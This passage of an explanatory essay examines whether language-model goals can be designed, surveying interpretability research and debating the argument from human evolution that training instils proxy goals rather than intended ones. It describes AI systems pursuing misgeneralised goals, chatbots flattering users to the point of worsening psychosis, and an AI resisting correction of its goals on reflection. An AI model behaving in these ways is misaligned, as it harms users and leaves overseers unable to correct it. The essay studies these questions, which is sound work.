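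Designers can also prove that a system meets its requirements, which selection never does. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, follows its specification in every case. The project took about 20 person-years. It's a strong counterexample to the idea that people can never foresee what a complicated system will do. But the proof assumes that the hardware works, and it doesn't cover any requirement that the specification leaves out.

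Design therefore works best when a system divides into nearly separate parts and somebody can write down what it should do. Language models are a hard case because nobody knows how to write a specification for a helpful answer, or even for a picture of a dog, and how far a trained network divides into parts is still an open question.

### From designed goals to trained networks

For decades, many AI researchers wrote rules for reasoning and planning by hand. Yudkowsky wanted to do something similar for goals, years before he became known for his pessimism. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out to describe the "design features and cognitive architecture" that would make an AI benevolent. His proposals included several layers of mistake detection and a "flight recorder", and he treated the differences between AI and human psychology as partly up to the designers.

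In his account, a Friendly AI must not need explicit instructions for every possible situation, and it should be sensitive to what its programmers intended, even where they expressed it badly. He therefore expected to design a structure that would learn human morality and keep it, rather than write all of it down. A developer following this plan would need to know which part of the system holds its goals and be able to build that part deliberately.

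The field moved away from deliberate design. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, summed up the field's history in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that used much more computing power for search and learning eventually overtook those programs. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Sutton was writing about performance and did not argue that systems built this way would be safe or that anyone would understand them.

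By 2025 Yudkowsky was describing AI very differently. In a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* titled "Grown, Not Crafted", he and Soares argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers in an AI but not what those numbers do once the procedure has finished. People who build these systems largely agree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure.

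The phrase is accurate about the parameters but somewhat understates what the engineers design. They choose how many layers a network has, how information moves between them, the training data, the training objective and the order of the training stages. These are design decisions in the ordinary sense, and each affects the result. But the engineers don't design the computation that the finished network carries out, which is where any goals would be.

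### How much of a trained network researchers can explain

An aircraft engineer knows what a part is for because somebody put it there for that purpose. The developers of a language model have to work out what its parts do after training, through research called interpretability. If interpretability succeeded completely, it might not matter much that nobody had designed the network, because developers could see what it does and correct it.

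*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares studying a language model to studying living things, because in both cases a simple process has produced intricate mechanisms. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Each of its artificial neurons, the simple units that make up the network, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the first using 30 million "features", which more often correspond to something recognisable. They could then trace which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

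One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check it, the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas in the original model with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had started the second line of a rhyming couplet. Suppressing them changed the ending. The model had picked a target and was writing towards it, which is a very modest kind of aim, but no programmer had written any such procedure.

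Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the field's explanations typically cover a narrow subset of abilities, prompts or neurons. VandeHei and Allen (September 2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that the makers of AI still could not fully control it because they did not fully understand it.

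The next month, Nick Cammarata took a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that neurons only looked tangled. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to establish the view he now rejects. The best-known tangled neuron, in an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In language models, Cammarata finds that neurons tend to start with one job and extend it. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

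Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

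Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center answered that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. But parts of the essay have independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one can trace a model's computation using about as few of its own neurons as features of a second network.

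The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent almost certainly measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons he can label, while Hilton presumably means the computation that the neurons perform together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives an idea of how far apart these are. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active for every word or piece of a word to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

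Even if every one of those 286,000 neurons had a correct label, researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do in combination. Simon would look for nearly separate groups. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers don't yet have a clear account of what the parts of a network's computation are, which makes it hard to tell whether they have found such a group. For now, researchers can use interpretability to check particular suspicions about a model, but it gives them far less knowledge of the model than a designer has of a bridge.

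### Building networks that are easier to understand

Developers could also try to train networks that are easier to separate into understandable parts. Cammarata has some evidence that this is possible. He retrained the old image-recognition network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary modern improvements to its architecture, which engineers had invented only to help deep networks learn better. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

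OpenAI has tried to get the same effect deliberately. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small, understandable circuits that were sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Erden and Faltings want a more thorough change. They compare machine learning to mid-twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which tracked gene frequencies and treated the organism's development as a black box. They think machine learning similarly tracks the error and ignores the structure inside the network. They blame this for networks' tendency to destroy old knowledge when they learn something new, and for engineers' inability to validate a network's internals, add their own knowledge to them or reuse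 a piece elsewhere.

Erden and Faltings take their remedy from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in an organism's growth affect its evolution. Some animals grow into a larger or smaller adult depending on how much food there is, because regulatory genes switch growth between the two forms. Without such a switch, selection could only produce one compromise size. Erden and Faltings propose learning systems that form similar switches, join their parts by weak linkage, and vary and select those parts while learning, none of which requires evolving a genome. They built two systems to demonstrate these principles.

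They seem to underrate existing networks. They write that earlier learning helps with new tasks only when the tasks are very similar. That is hard to reconcile with language models, which can be trained into good assistants on 1,000 examples after pretraining on raw text. Many large models also already contain a switch. In a "mixture of experts", a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, although the developers fix the number of sub-networks beforehand.

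Erden and Faltings would build in a general way of acquiring structure rather than knowledge of any subject, so Sutton's lesson is not a decisive objection to their proposal. The lesson does suggest that the right test is whether the method keeps improving with more data and computing power, which two demonstrations can't settle. A developer who had to choose between a legible system and a much more capable one would also be under strong commercial pressure to choose the more capable one.

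## The argument that training does not instil the intended goal

Since developers can't write a goal directly into a language model, they train the model to behave as they want and hope that suitable goals come with the behaviour. Yudkowsky, Soares and others think human evolution gives a reason to doubt this. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes according to how many copies of themselves they left.
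2. The animals that resulted, including humans, do not pursue gene copying. They pursue proxies for it, such as sweetness, sex and status.
3. When people changed their environment, the proxies came apart from gene copying, and people went on pursuing the proxies.
4. Training an AI is like natural selection in whatever respect led to steps 2 and 3.
5. A capable AI will therefore pursue something other than its training objective, and this may show only when its circumstances change.

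Most critics attack step 4, though some also deny that selection ever had a goal for humans to miss.

The argument also assumes that a capable AI will pursue something, though some products of selection, such as Thompson's circuit, have no goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they mean "want" in a mundane sense. A chess program that defends its pieces, lays traps and wins behaves as if it wants to win. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares find "wantlike" behaviour even in amoebas and thermostats. But the argument requires an AI that, unlike a thermostat, can think of new ways to get what it pursues, since that is how humans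 came to invent contraception.

Failing to instil the training objective isn't always bad. Suppose developers want a model to help people but reward it for winning their approval. If the model came to care about helping people, it would have the goal they intended, even though training rewarded something else. An argument that the AI would be dangerous therefore also needs a claim about what it is likely to pursue instead of the training objective.

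### From adaptation executers to mesa-optimizers

The account of human desires in steps 2 and 3 draws mainly on Tooby and Cosmides's description of organisms as adaptation-executers. They were arguing with other behavioural researchers, many of whom described animals as trying to leave as many descendants as possible. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the varied social systems within a species might all follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". They reply that selection tends to raise fitness, but that it is a "seductive error" to conclude that the animal aims to raise its fitness.

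Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, had already given an alternative, that selection can act on behaviour only through the mechanisms that produce it. A newborn herring gull pecks at a red dot on its mother's beak, which prompts her to bring up food. Neither bird needs any notion of descendants. This works because beaks with red dots have long been associated with food. Humans have spent more than 99 per cent of their history as hunter-gatherers, so Cosmides and Tooby expected human mechanisms to misfire in situations with no precedent, just as the ability to walk is no use to someone who runs off a cliff. Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, added that since the Neolithic at the latest, culture has changed human circumstances far faster than selection could follow.

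In November 2007, Yudkowsky applied these ideas to taste buds in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He wrote that they suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operate in one of cheap chocolate. The LessWrong Wiki suggests testing this by checking whether people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, as they would if taste tracked fitness.

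The same month, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection had produced so many separate desires when it favoured only one thing. He was glad of these "thousand shards of desire" because they include love, music and curiosity. The essay is about where human values come from and doesn't argue that AI training will go wrong.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the general argument about AI in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. When a model trained by gradient descent is itself an optimizer, they call the model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta") and gradient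 descent the base optimizer. If natural selection is treated as the base optimizer, a person planning a meal is a mesa-optimizer, while a gull chick pecking at a dot probably isn't.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why the inner objective might differ from the outer one. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains two of them. Several objectives may fit the training data equally well, as with Hanada's dogs in the snow. Training may also favour simple objectives, and avoiding pain and hunger, for example, is much simpler than maximising inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues presented a mismatch between the two objectives as a risk that researchers should study, and left open how often it would occur.

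By 2022 Yudkowsky was much more confident. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that Soares later elaborated, he wrote that training hard on an exact and simple loss function does not create a system that pursues that function in new environments. He said this had happened in human evolution, the only case we know about. In a passage that *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes, he estimated that farming arrived about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans. He wrote that even farming did not immediately separate human desires from reproduction, which happened later with a burst of new technology. If AI follows the same course, a long record of good behaviour would not show that it has the right goals.

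Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument to a general audience in 2025, in "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter opens with two aliens who watch the ancestors of humans about a million years ago and try to predict what their descendants will want. One reasons that selection rewards only the spread of genes, so intelligent humans will care only about that. The other correctly predicts that humans will have a collection of drives that merely went along with spreading genes.

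### Why selection produced proxies

The first alien's mistake is understandable, because one might expect selection to have favoured people who cared only about inclusive fitness. Such people would eat well, choose mates carefully and never use contraception.

Part of the explanation is that no ancestor could have represented the goal. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that the concept is subtle. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of a person's genes but don't count as close relatives for this purpose, because only genetic variation within a species matters. Even a person who had wanted to maximise inclusive fitness 50,000 years ago would have known too little about heredity, disease or nutrition to do it well.

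Proxies also bring the reward closer to the behaviour. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps an animal alive through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal's brain can't learn from a result that comes nine months later and depends on many other factors, but it can easily learn from a pleasant taste. It then only has to work out how to get more apples off the tree.

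Such a proxy was also much easier to build. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two ways a squirrel might come to store nuts. It could understand winter, hunger, mating and how they connect, and store nuts as part of a plan, or it could simply have an urge to hide nuts. The urge requires far less brain, and even a slight urge is slightly useful. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any brain could have made such a plan.

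The simple solution can be quite bad. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they had hidden, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. They also mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that an experimenter has silenced, though a beaver that wanted an intact dam would fix it.

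This explanation works for squirrels but doesn't by itself cover humans, who can plan. Yudkowsky argues that planning evolved late and served desires that already existed. A programmer who had just given a creature the ability to reason might replace its appetites with one goal and a list of facts, such as that fatty food usually helps achieve it. Natural selection makes only small changes that work at each step, so it can't reorganise a brain this way, just as it can't turn the vertebrate retina around. Using planning to get food and sex was one such small change.

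Yudkowsky thinks a creature that pursued only reproduction is possible in principle. It would eat without feeling hungry, because it would know that starving would prevent it from having children. Tooby and Cosmides disagree. In their 1989 paper they call a general fitness maximiser impossible even in principle, partly because attempts to build AI had suggested that even simple mental tasks need complicated specialised machinery. That evidence looks weaker now that one general training method has produced models that translate, write programs and prove theorems. But if they are right about fitness, the human case is less worrying for AI, because it would show that fitness is an unusually hard goal to give a mind, rather than that training usually fails to instil the intended goal.

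The reasons evolution gave humans proxies for its goal apply only partly to AI. The concept of helpfulness appears many thousands of times in a language model's pretraining text before anyone trains the model to be helpful, and the model's reward arrives within minutes rather than generations. Human ancestors had neither advantage. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like evolution, strengthens whatever most easily improves results at that moment, and that the data often fits two targets equally well. For example, most training examples fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped". They think this is part of why chatbots have flattered users, in some cases to the point of worsening a psychosis. An engineer who could install a goal directly would choose what actually benefits the user, and a model with that goal would praise people only when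 praise helped them.

### Sucralose and contraception

Sucralose, the sweetener sold as Splenda, is the book's main example of how a proxy, sweetness, can be satisfied without the energy it originally indicated. It is a chemically altered sugar that tastes about 600 times as sweet as ordinary sugar and provides almost no energy. A can of cola contains about 39 grams of sugar, or 150 calories. Roughly 65 milligrams of sucralose would make it just as sweet.

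Suppose an ancestor had one of three dispositions: to seek sweetness, to seek sugar, or to seek whatever would lead to more descendants. Any of the three would have led the ancestor to eat ripe fruit and honey. Selection acts only on results, so it could not distinguish between them, and the taste for sweetness was the easiest to evolve. The three dispositions would lead to different choices about a diet drink. Someone who wants sweetness will like it, someone who wants sugar will not choose it, and someone who wants descendants has no particular reason to drink it.

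People want sweetness itself and will go to some trouble to get it without the calories. Sucralose is therefore a better example of a proxy than of harm to fitness, because where food is cheap, a person who drinks diet cola instead of the sugary kind may well be healthier for it.

Selection can also correct a proxy if it misleads often enough. A West African plant produces berries containing an intensely sweet protein that provides very little energy, and some biologists think gorillas have evolved taste receptors that no longer respond to it. Chemists invented sucralose only in the 1970s, too recently for humans to have evolved a similar change.

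Yudkowsky and Soares care as much about whether the mismatch can be predicted as about the mismatch itself. The second alien could have guessed that humans would like sweet food for its own sake, but to predict diet cola it would also have had to foresee industrial chemistry and a society in which people have too much to eat. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users so that it can charge higher monthly fees. They suggest that a powerful Mink might prefer conversations made of strings of nonsense words, which would be to delighted users as sucralose is to sugar. No user typed such strings during training, so training had no chance to correct the preference. The story illustrates the claim well, but it is fiction and not evidence.

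Contraception is a much clearer case of lost fitness. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. People compete for promotions and university places, while sperm banks have to pay their donors. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to all disease without changing its personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it. If so, parents love the child and hardly care about its genes.

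One reply is that many people do want children, so selection partly produced the goal it favoured, and an AI might similarly care about people at least somewhat. Soares defends two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which should be uncontroversial, is that humans don't literally maximise inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second, more controversial, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky argue that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like at the expense of reproduction, so the overlap between what people want and what selection favoured shrinks as their options multiply. They expect a powerful AI to find a way to get what it values without being friendly, as contraception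 lets people have sex without having children. This is plausible if the AI values only the outward signs of friendliness, but less so if it values the people themselves.

### The premises that evolution does not supply

Steps 1 to 5 alone would give little support for predicting human extinction. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that the 2025 book does not rely on them alone. In his reconstruction, evolution supports only a weak claim, and the book adds other claims to reach its strong conclusion. Gillen was replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks that developers have kinds of control over AI that selection never had.

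| Premises | What follows from them and the rows above | What would support them |
|---|---|---|
| The link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated, and we understand it poorly | Aligning an AI is not trivial, and careless people should not try | Human evolution, and odd behaviour in existing models |
| Some of the complications are hard to spot, and some are hard to fix | Alignment is moderately difficult or worse, depending on the most troublesome complications | Experience with testing and correcting models |
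| Some complications appear only after long deliberation and learning, after the AI reflects on and corrects itself, or after AIs have built new AIs | Removing them all is unrealistic with anything like present understanding | Arguments about systems more capable than today's |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if every complication were visible early and easy to solve, they would claim only that everyone dies if any *fool* builds the thing. On this reading, showing that AI training differs from evolution weakens the top row but not the others. A critic also has to show that developers can find and fix the complications, including those that appear late.

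Gillen's version is better organised than the original. The book, written for a popular audience, does not clearly separate what a single training run produces from what happens when developers inspect the results, change something and train again. MacAskill's readers could fairly take the evolution story to be more central to the argument. Gillen also concedes that chapter 4 gives some examples of complications that are hard to spot but doesn't support the claim that they are hard to fix.

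Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about reflection in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*. A sufficiently intelligent AI will understand what its makers wanted, but they argue that it would judge any correction to its goals by the goals it already has. It would have a reason to fix bad predictions about biology experiments, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would have no such reason to change that desire, because keeping it would lead to more giant cheesecakes. Similarly, people who learn what natural selection favoured don't start donating to sperm banks as a result.

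An AI that reflects on its goals might even remove ones that its developers had managed to instil. Yudkowsky and Soares describe curiosity as a rough substitute for calculating how much information is worth. An AI that could do the calculation, and that had no fondness for curiosity, might delete the impulse. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that early progress toward humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon".

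The reasoning about cheesecakes also applies to good goals. An AI that cared about people, and cared about continuing to do so, would protect that concern when it modified itself. Reflection therefore preserves goals that are firmly in place, and it is most dangerous when training has instilled only some of what the developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that real minds are messier. People have come to care about the victims of slavery after years of not caring, and some adults trace their whole philosophy to a thought they happened to have at the age of six. These examples show that reflection can change a mind in unexpected ways, but not that it usually makes a mind less kind, and in the slavery example people came to care more.

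### Evidence, aid to intuition and proof of possibility

The likeness in step 4 has to be closest when someone uses evolution as direct evidence that AI training will probably fail. Doomimir, the pessimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), does this when he calls evolution "our only example" of an outer process producing a general intelligence. He grants that selection and gradient descent differ, but thinks the differences are irrelevant to the lesson. By Hesse's test for analogies, he would have to show that none of these differences removes whatever caused the human proxies.

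Even a perfect likeness would leave us with a single case. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for someone who begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After $s$ failures in $n$ trials, it gives the chance of failure in the next trial as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

By Laplace's rule of succession, one failure in one trial gives a 2/3 probability that the next trial will fail. That would be an alarming risk, but it's far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. Other animals add little to the count, since none of them could have understood fitness.

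Much of their confidence comes instead from the belief that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing the winning number. But training, unlike a lottery, does not draw at random. The review also gives the critics' answer that a similar count would "prove" that large neural networks can't generalise. Of the parameter settings that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks routinely succeed.

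Evolution can instead serve as an aid to intuition, by suggesting things to look for in AI training, such as two targets that the training data can't separate, or a shallow drive that was easier to produce than a considered goal. The evidence then comes from the AI, so the two processes need hardly any similarity, but the comparison adds no weight to the final argument. Sceptics add that researchers have learned very little else about gradient descent from thinking about evolution, such as which variants work best, so they see no special reason to trust what it suggests about goals.

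Evolution can also serve as proof that a failure of this kind is possible. Humans are a counterexample to some people's assumption that an intelligent system will want whatever the process that produced it rewarded consistently enough, provided that humans have aims and those aims differ from what selection rewarded. One counterexample is enough to refute the assumption, even if evolution doesn't resemble gradient descent in detail. But a developer can't infer from one counterexample how often such failures occur, or whether a particular training method would avoid them.

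## Whether evolution had a goal that humans missed

The argument that training will not instil the intended goal starts from the claims that natural selection favoured one thing, the copying of genes, and that the humans it produced pursue other things. Critics dispute both claims. Some think selection never had a single target, and others think humans have done better by selection's standard than almost any other large animal.

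### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait is the real target. He imagines breeding moths for a pale colour that depends on one gene, which has a light and a dark version. He starts with 100 moths that carry 120 light copies of the gene and 80 dark ones. He breeds all the moths with two light copies, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark copies. If each moth he breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5.

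This breeder is selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say he is selecting for fitness. The two figures measure how much he favours paleness. Sotala thinks the same is true in the wild, where birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives him some support. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

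The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Soot from English factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria produce a toxin together with an antidote. Once they have killed every rival that lacks the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote too, and bacteria that make both have the advantage again. Sotala concludes that we should compare human desires with the specific things selection favoured in humans, such as looking after children, and that humans mostly still want those things. If so, an AI that developers trained consistently towards one goal might keep to it better than humans, who have many competing desires.

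A commenter on Sotala's post accepted nearly all of the biology but rejected the conclusion, arguing that conditions shift in reinforcement learning too. A Go program that learns by playing copies of itself may win with a trick until the copies learn to defend against it, yet its developers are training it to win the whole time. Sotala answered that the Go program is always rewarded for winning, while the bacteria gain first from making the toxin and later from not making it. But "leave more copies than your rivals" covers both halves of the bacterial cycle, just as "win" covers both stages of the Go program's training, so the two cases differ less than he suggests.

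Another commenter pointed out that anyone who selects for a result also selects for every trait that happens to produce it at the time. There is no separate way to select for "fitness itself". Sotala's description and the usual one therefore fit the same history. If Sotala is right, an AI will keep the dispositions that training rewarded, but that is reassuring only if they include the one its developers intended.

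The argument can also be made without assuming that evolution had a goal. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between two LessWrong users, TekhneMakre and Jacob Cannell. TekhneMakre begins by defending the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, but eventually drops the word "misaligned". Evolution doesn't plan and has no preferences about the future, so nobody can be misaligned with it in the way an AI could be misaligned with people. TekhneMakre instead suggests "selection-misalignment" for cases where an agent pursues a proxy for whatever the process selected. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument but objects to the stronger claim that human history shows AI will by default end up pursuing something almost unrecognisable.

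### What counts as a copy

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that anyone could use PCR, a standard laboratory method for copying DNA, to fill a gallon jar with their own DNA. Hardly anyone does, and he offered this, perhaps not very seriously, as a sign of misalignment.

A jar of DNA has no fitness, though, because nothing in it passes to another generation. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attributes this sort of mistake to confusing two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a functional RNA. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, such as whatever makes a moth and its offspring darker than other moths. Selection works on Mendelian genes. If it favoured the molecules themselves, animals would fill their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would take very few resources. Some animals instead get rid of copies they already have. Human red blood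 cells eject their nuclei, and the DNA inside, as they mature, and a minute wasp called *Megaphragma mymaripenne* loses the nuclei of most of its neurons.

In the essay, Peralice infers that people who want to pass on their traits want exactly what selection favoured, and that most people do want a future full of creatures like themselves. The first claim is a fair correction to anyone who thinks parents should care about DNA itself. The second goes too far, because selection acts on differences within a species, and a general wish for people to exist doesn't favour one person's genetic variants over a neighbour's.

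AI writers add some confusion of their own with "inclusive genetic fitness", which they use sometimes for the success of a gene and sometimes for the success of a person. Biologists normally apply inclusive fitness to an individual, and the definition that W. D. Hamilton gave in 1964 is narrower than "how many of my genes are around". Take the individual's offspring, leave out those it owes to help from others, and add the extra offspring that its own help gave to relatives, multiplied by relatedness. Suppose a woman raises three children, one of whom survived only because of a grandmother's help, and she enables her sister to raise two more children than the sister could have raised alone. Her inclusive fitness is

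$$3 - 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = 3.$$

Children that the sister would have had anyway add nothing, so nobody gets a high score just by belonging to a large family.

### Eight billion copies

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, calls humans an enormous success based on their numbers so far. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. Over the last 10,000 years or so, humans have reshaped the world to suit their own desires, and their population has grown enormously. Cannell infers that any gap between those desires and fitness did very little damage.

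He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop breeding, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by animals such as dinosaurs or elephants. But as far as anyone knows, no other lineage has ever built a civilisation. The lack of ruins therefore shows that technological species are rare, and is only weak evidence about how often such species stop breeding.

TekhneMakre objected, in the comments on Cannell's essay, that selection doesn't favour large totals. It favours genes that increase their share of the population, even at the population's expense. Suppose that carriers of gene A have 5 per cent more offspring than other individuals, but that A also makes life harder for everyone, and cuts all families by 20 per cent once the whole population carries it. For simplicity, let each individual have one parent. If A's share is now $p$, its share in the next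 generation is

$$\frac{1.05\,p\,(1-0.2p)}{1.05\,p\,(1-0.2p)+(1-p)(1-0.2p)}=\frac{1.05\,p}{1+0.05\,p}.$$

The harm falls equally on carriers and non-carriers, so it gives neither an advantage. Once A has spread to everyone, a population that used to be stable shrinks by 16 per cent a generation. Something like this happens when bushes evolve into trees. A trunk lets a plant shade its neighbours, but a forest produces less fruit than the bushes did.

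Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure. Selection between groups is usually much weaker than selection within them. But TekhneMakre's point doesn't show that humans failed either. The shares of all the human variants of a gene always add up to 100 per cent, so by this measure only particular variants, or the people who carry them, can succeed or fail, not humanity as a whole.

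Katja Grace (2023), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, proposes an even broader standard than Cannell's. In her view, natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. By that standard, a species with a decent chance of reaching other galaxies is doing astonishingly well, although she also sees a large risk that it will destroy itself first. Her standard loosely resembles Thodayan fitness, one of the four definitions in *Concepts of fitness and selection*. It is named after the geneticist John Thoday, who defined fitness as the chance of having descendants after a very long time, such as 100 million years.

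Several readers of Grace's essay answered that selection will favour individuals who are driving their own group extinct, as long as those individuals' share of the group grows in the meantime. Another reply, which seems more damaging to the comparison with AI, is that surviving and gathering resources help with almost any goal. A species that had drifted far from what selection favoured would therefore probably still be good at both, and so would an AI that had drifted far from its developers' intentions. In their dialogue, TekhneMakre makes a similar objection to Cannell's point about the eight billion people alive. People developed technology for their own purposes, and for a time this also happened to increase the population. Cannell thinks that "for a time" assumes the collapse that TekhneMakre is supposed to be arguing for.

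### Births per person

The United Nations estimated that women had an average of about 2.25 children in 2024, compared with about 5 in the 1960s. In more than half of countries, the average was below 2.1, which is roughly what a population with low child mortality needs to replace itself. In South Korea it was 0.75. At that rate, 100 people have about 37 children, 14 grandchildren and 5 great-grandchildren. The UN expected the world's population to peak in the 2080s at around 10.3 billion.

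The average number of surviving children per woman worldwide is now close to the historical norm. Between the start of farming and 1700, the population grew by roughly 1 per cent a generation. Women gave birth to many more children than they do now, but so many died that each copy of a gene left barely more than one copy in the next generation. People today could raise far more children than their ancestors could, but they choose not to. In Grace's wording of the standard complaint, people who really cared about spreading their genes would use today's wealth to have families of fifty.

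Contraception also matters less to this question than it may seem. Sotala points out that foragers have long limited their families, often by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, whose children depend on them well into their teens, generally want fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala infers that selection gave people desires for both sex and children, and a way of weighing these against other desires as circumstances change. He thinks modern people still do this. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22 per cent of adults neither had children nor wanted any.

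This is a good answer to the claim that people wanted only sex and that the pill exposed it, but it doesn't remove the mismatch. A forager who had to carry her children from camp to camp might well raise more children to adulthood by giving birth to fewer. A well-off couple in Seoul faces no such limit, and if the same inherited way of weighing things leads them to have one child or none, it no longer increases the number of children they raise.

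Selection, the outer process, may eventually correct this failure, but only after it has happened. One commenter on Cannell's essay argues that people who want large families will leave more descendants, some of whom will inherit that desire. Another doubts that selection can keep up with cultural change.

### What people would choose with more power

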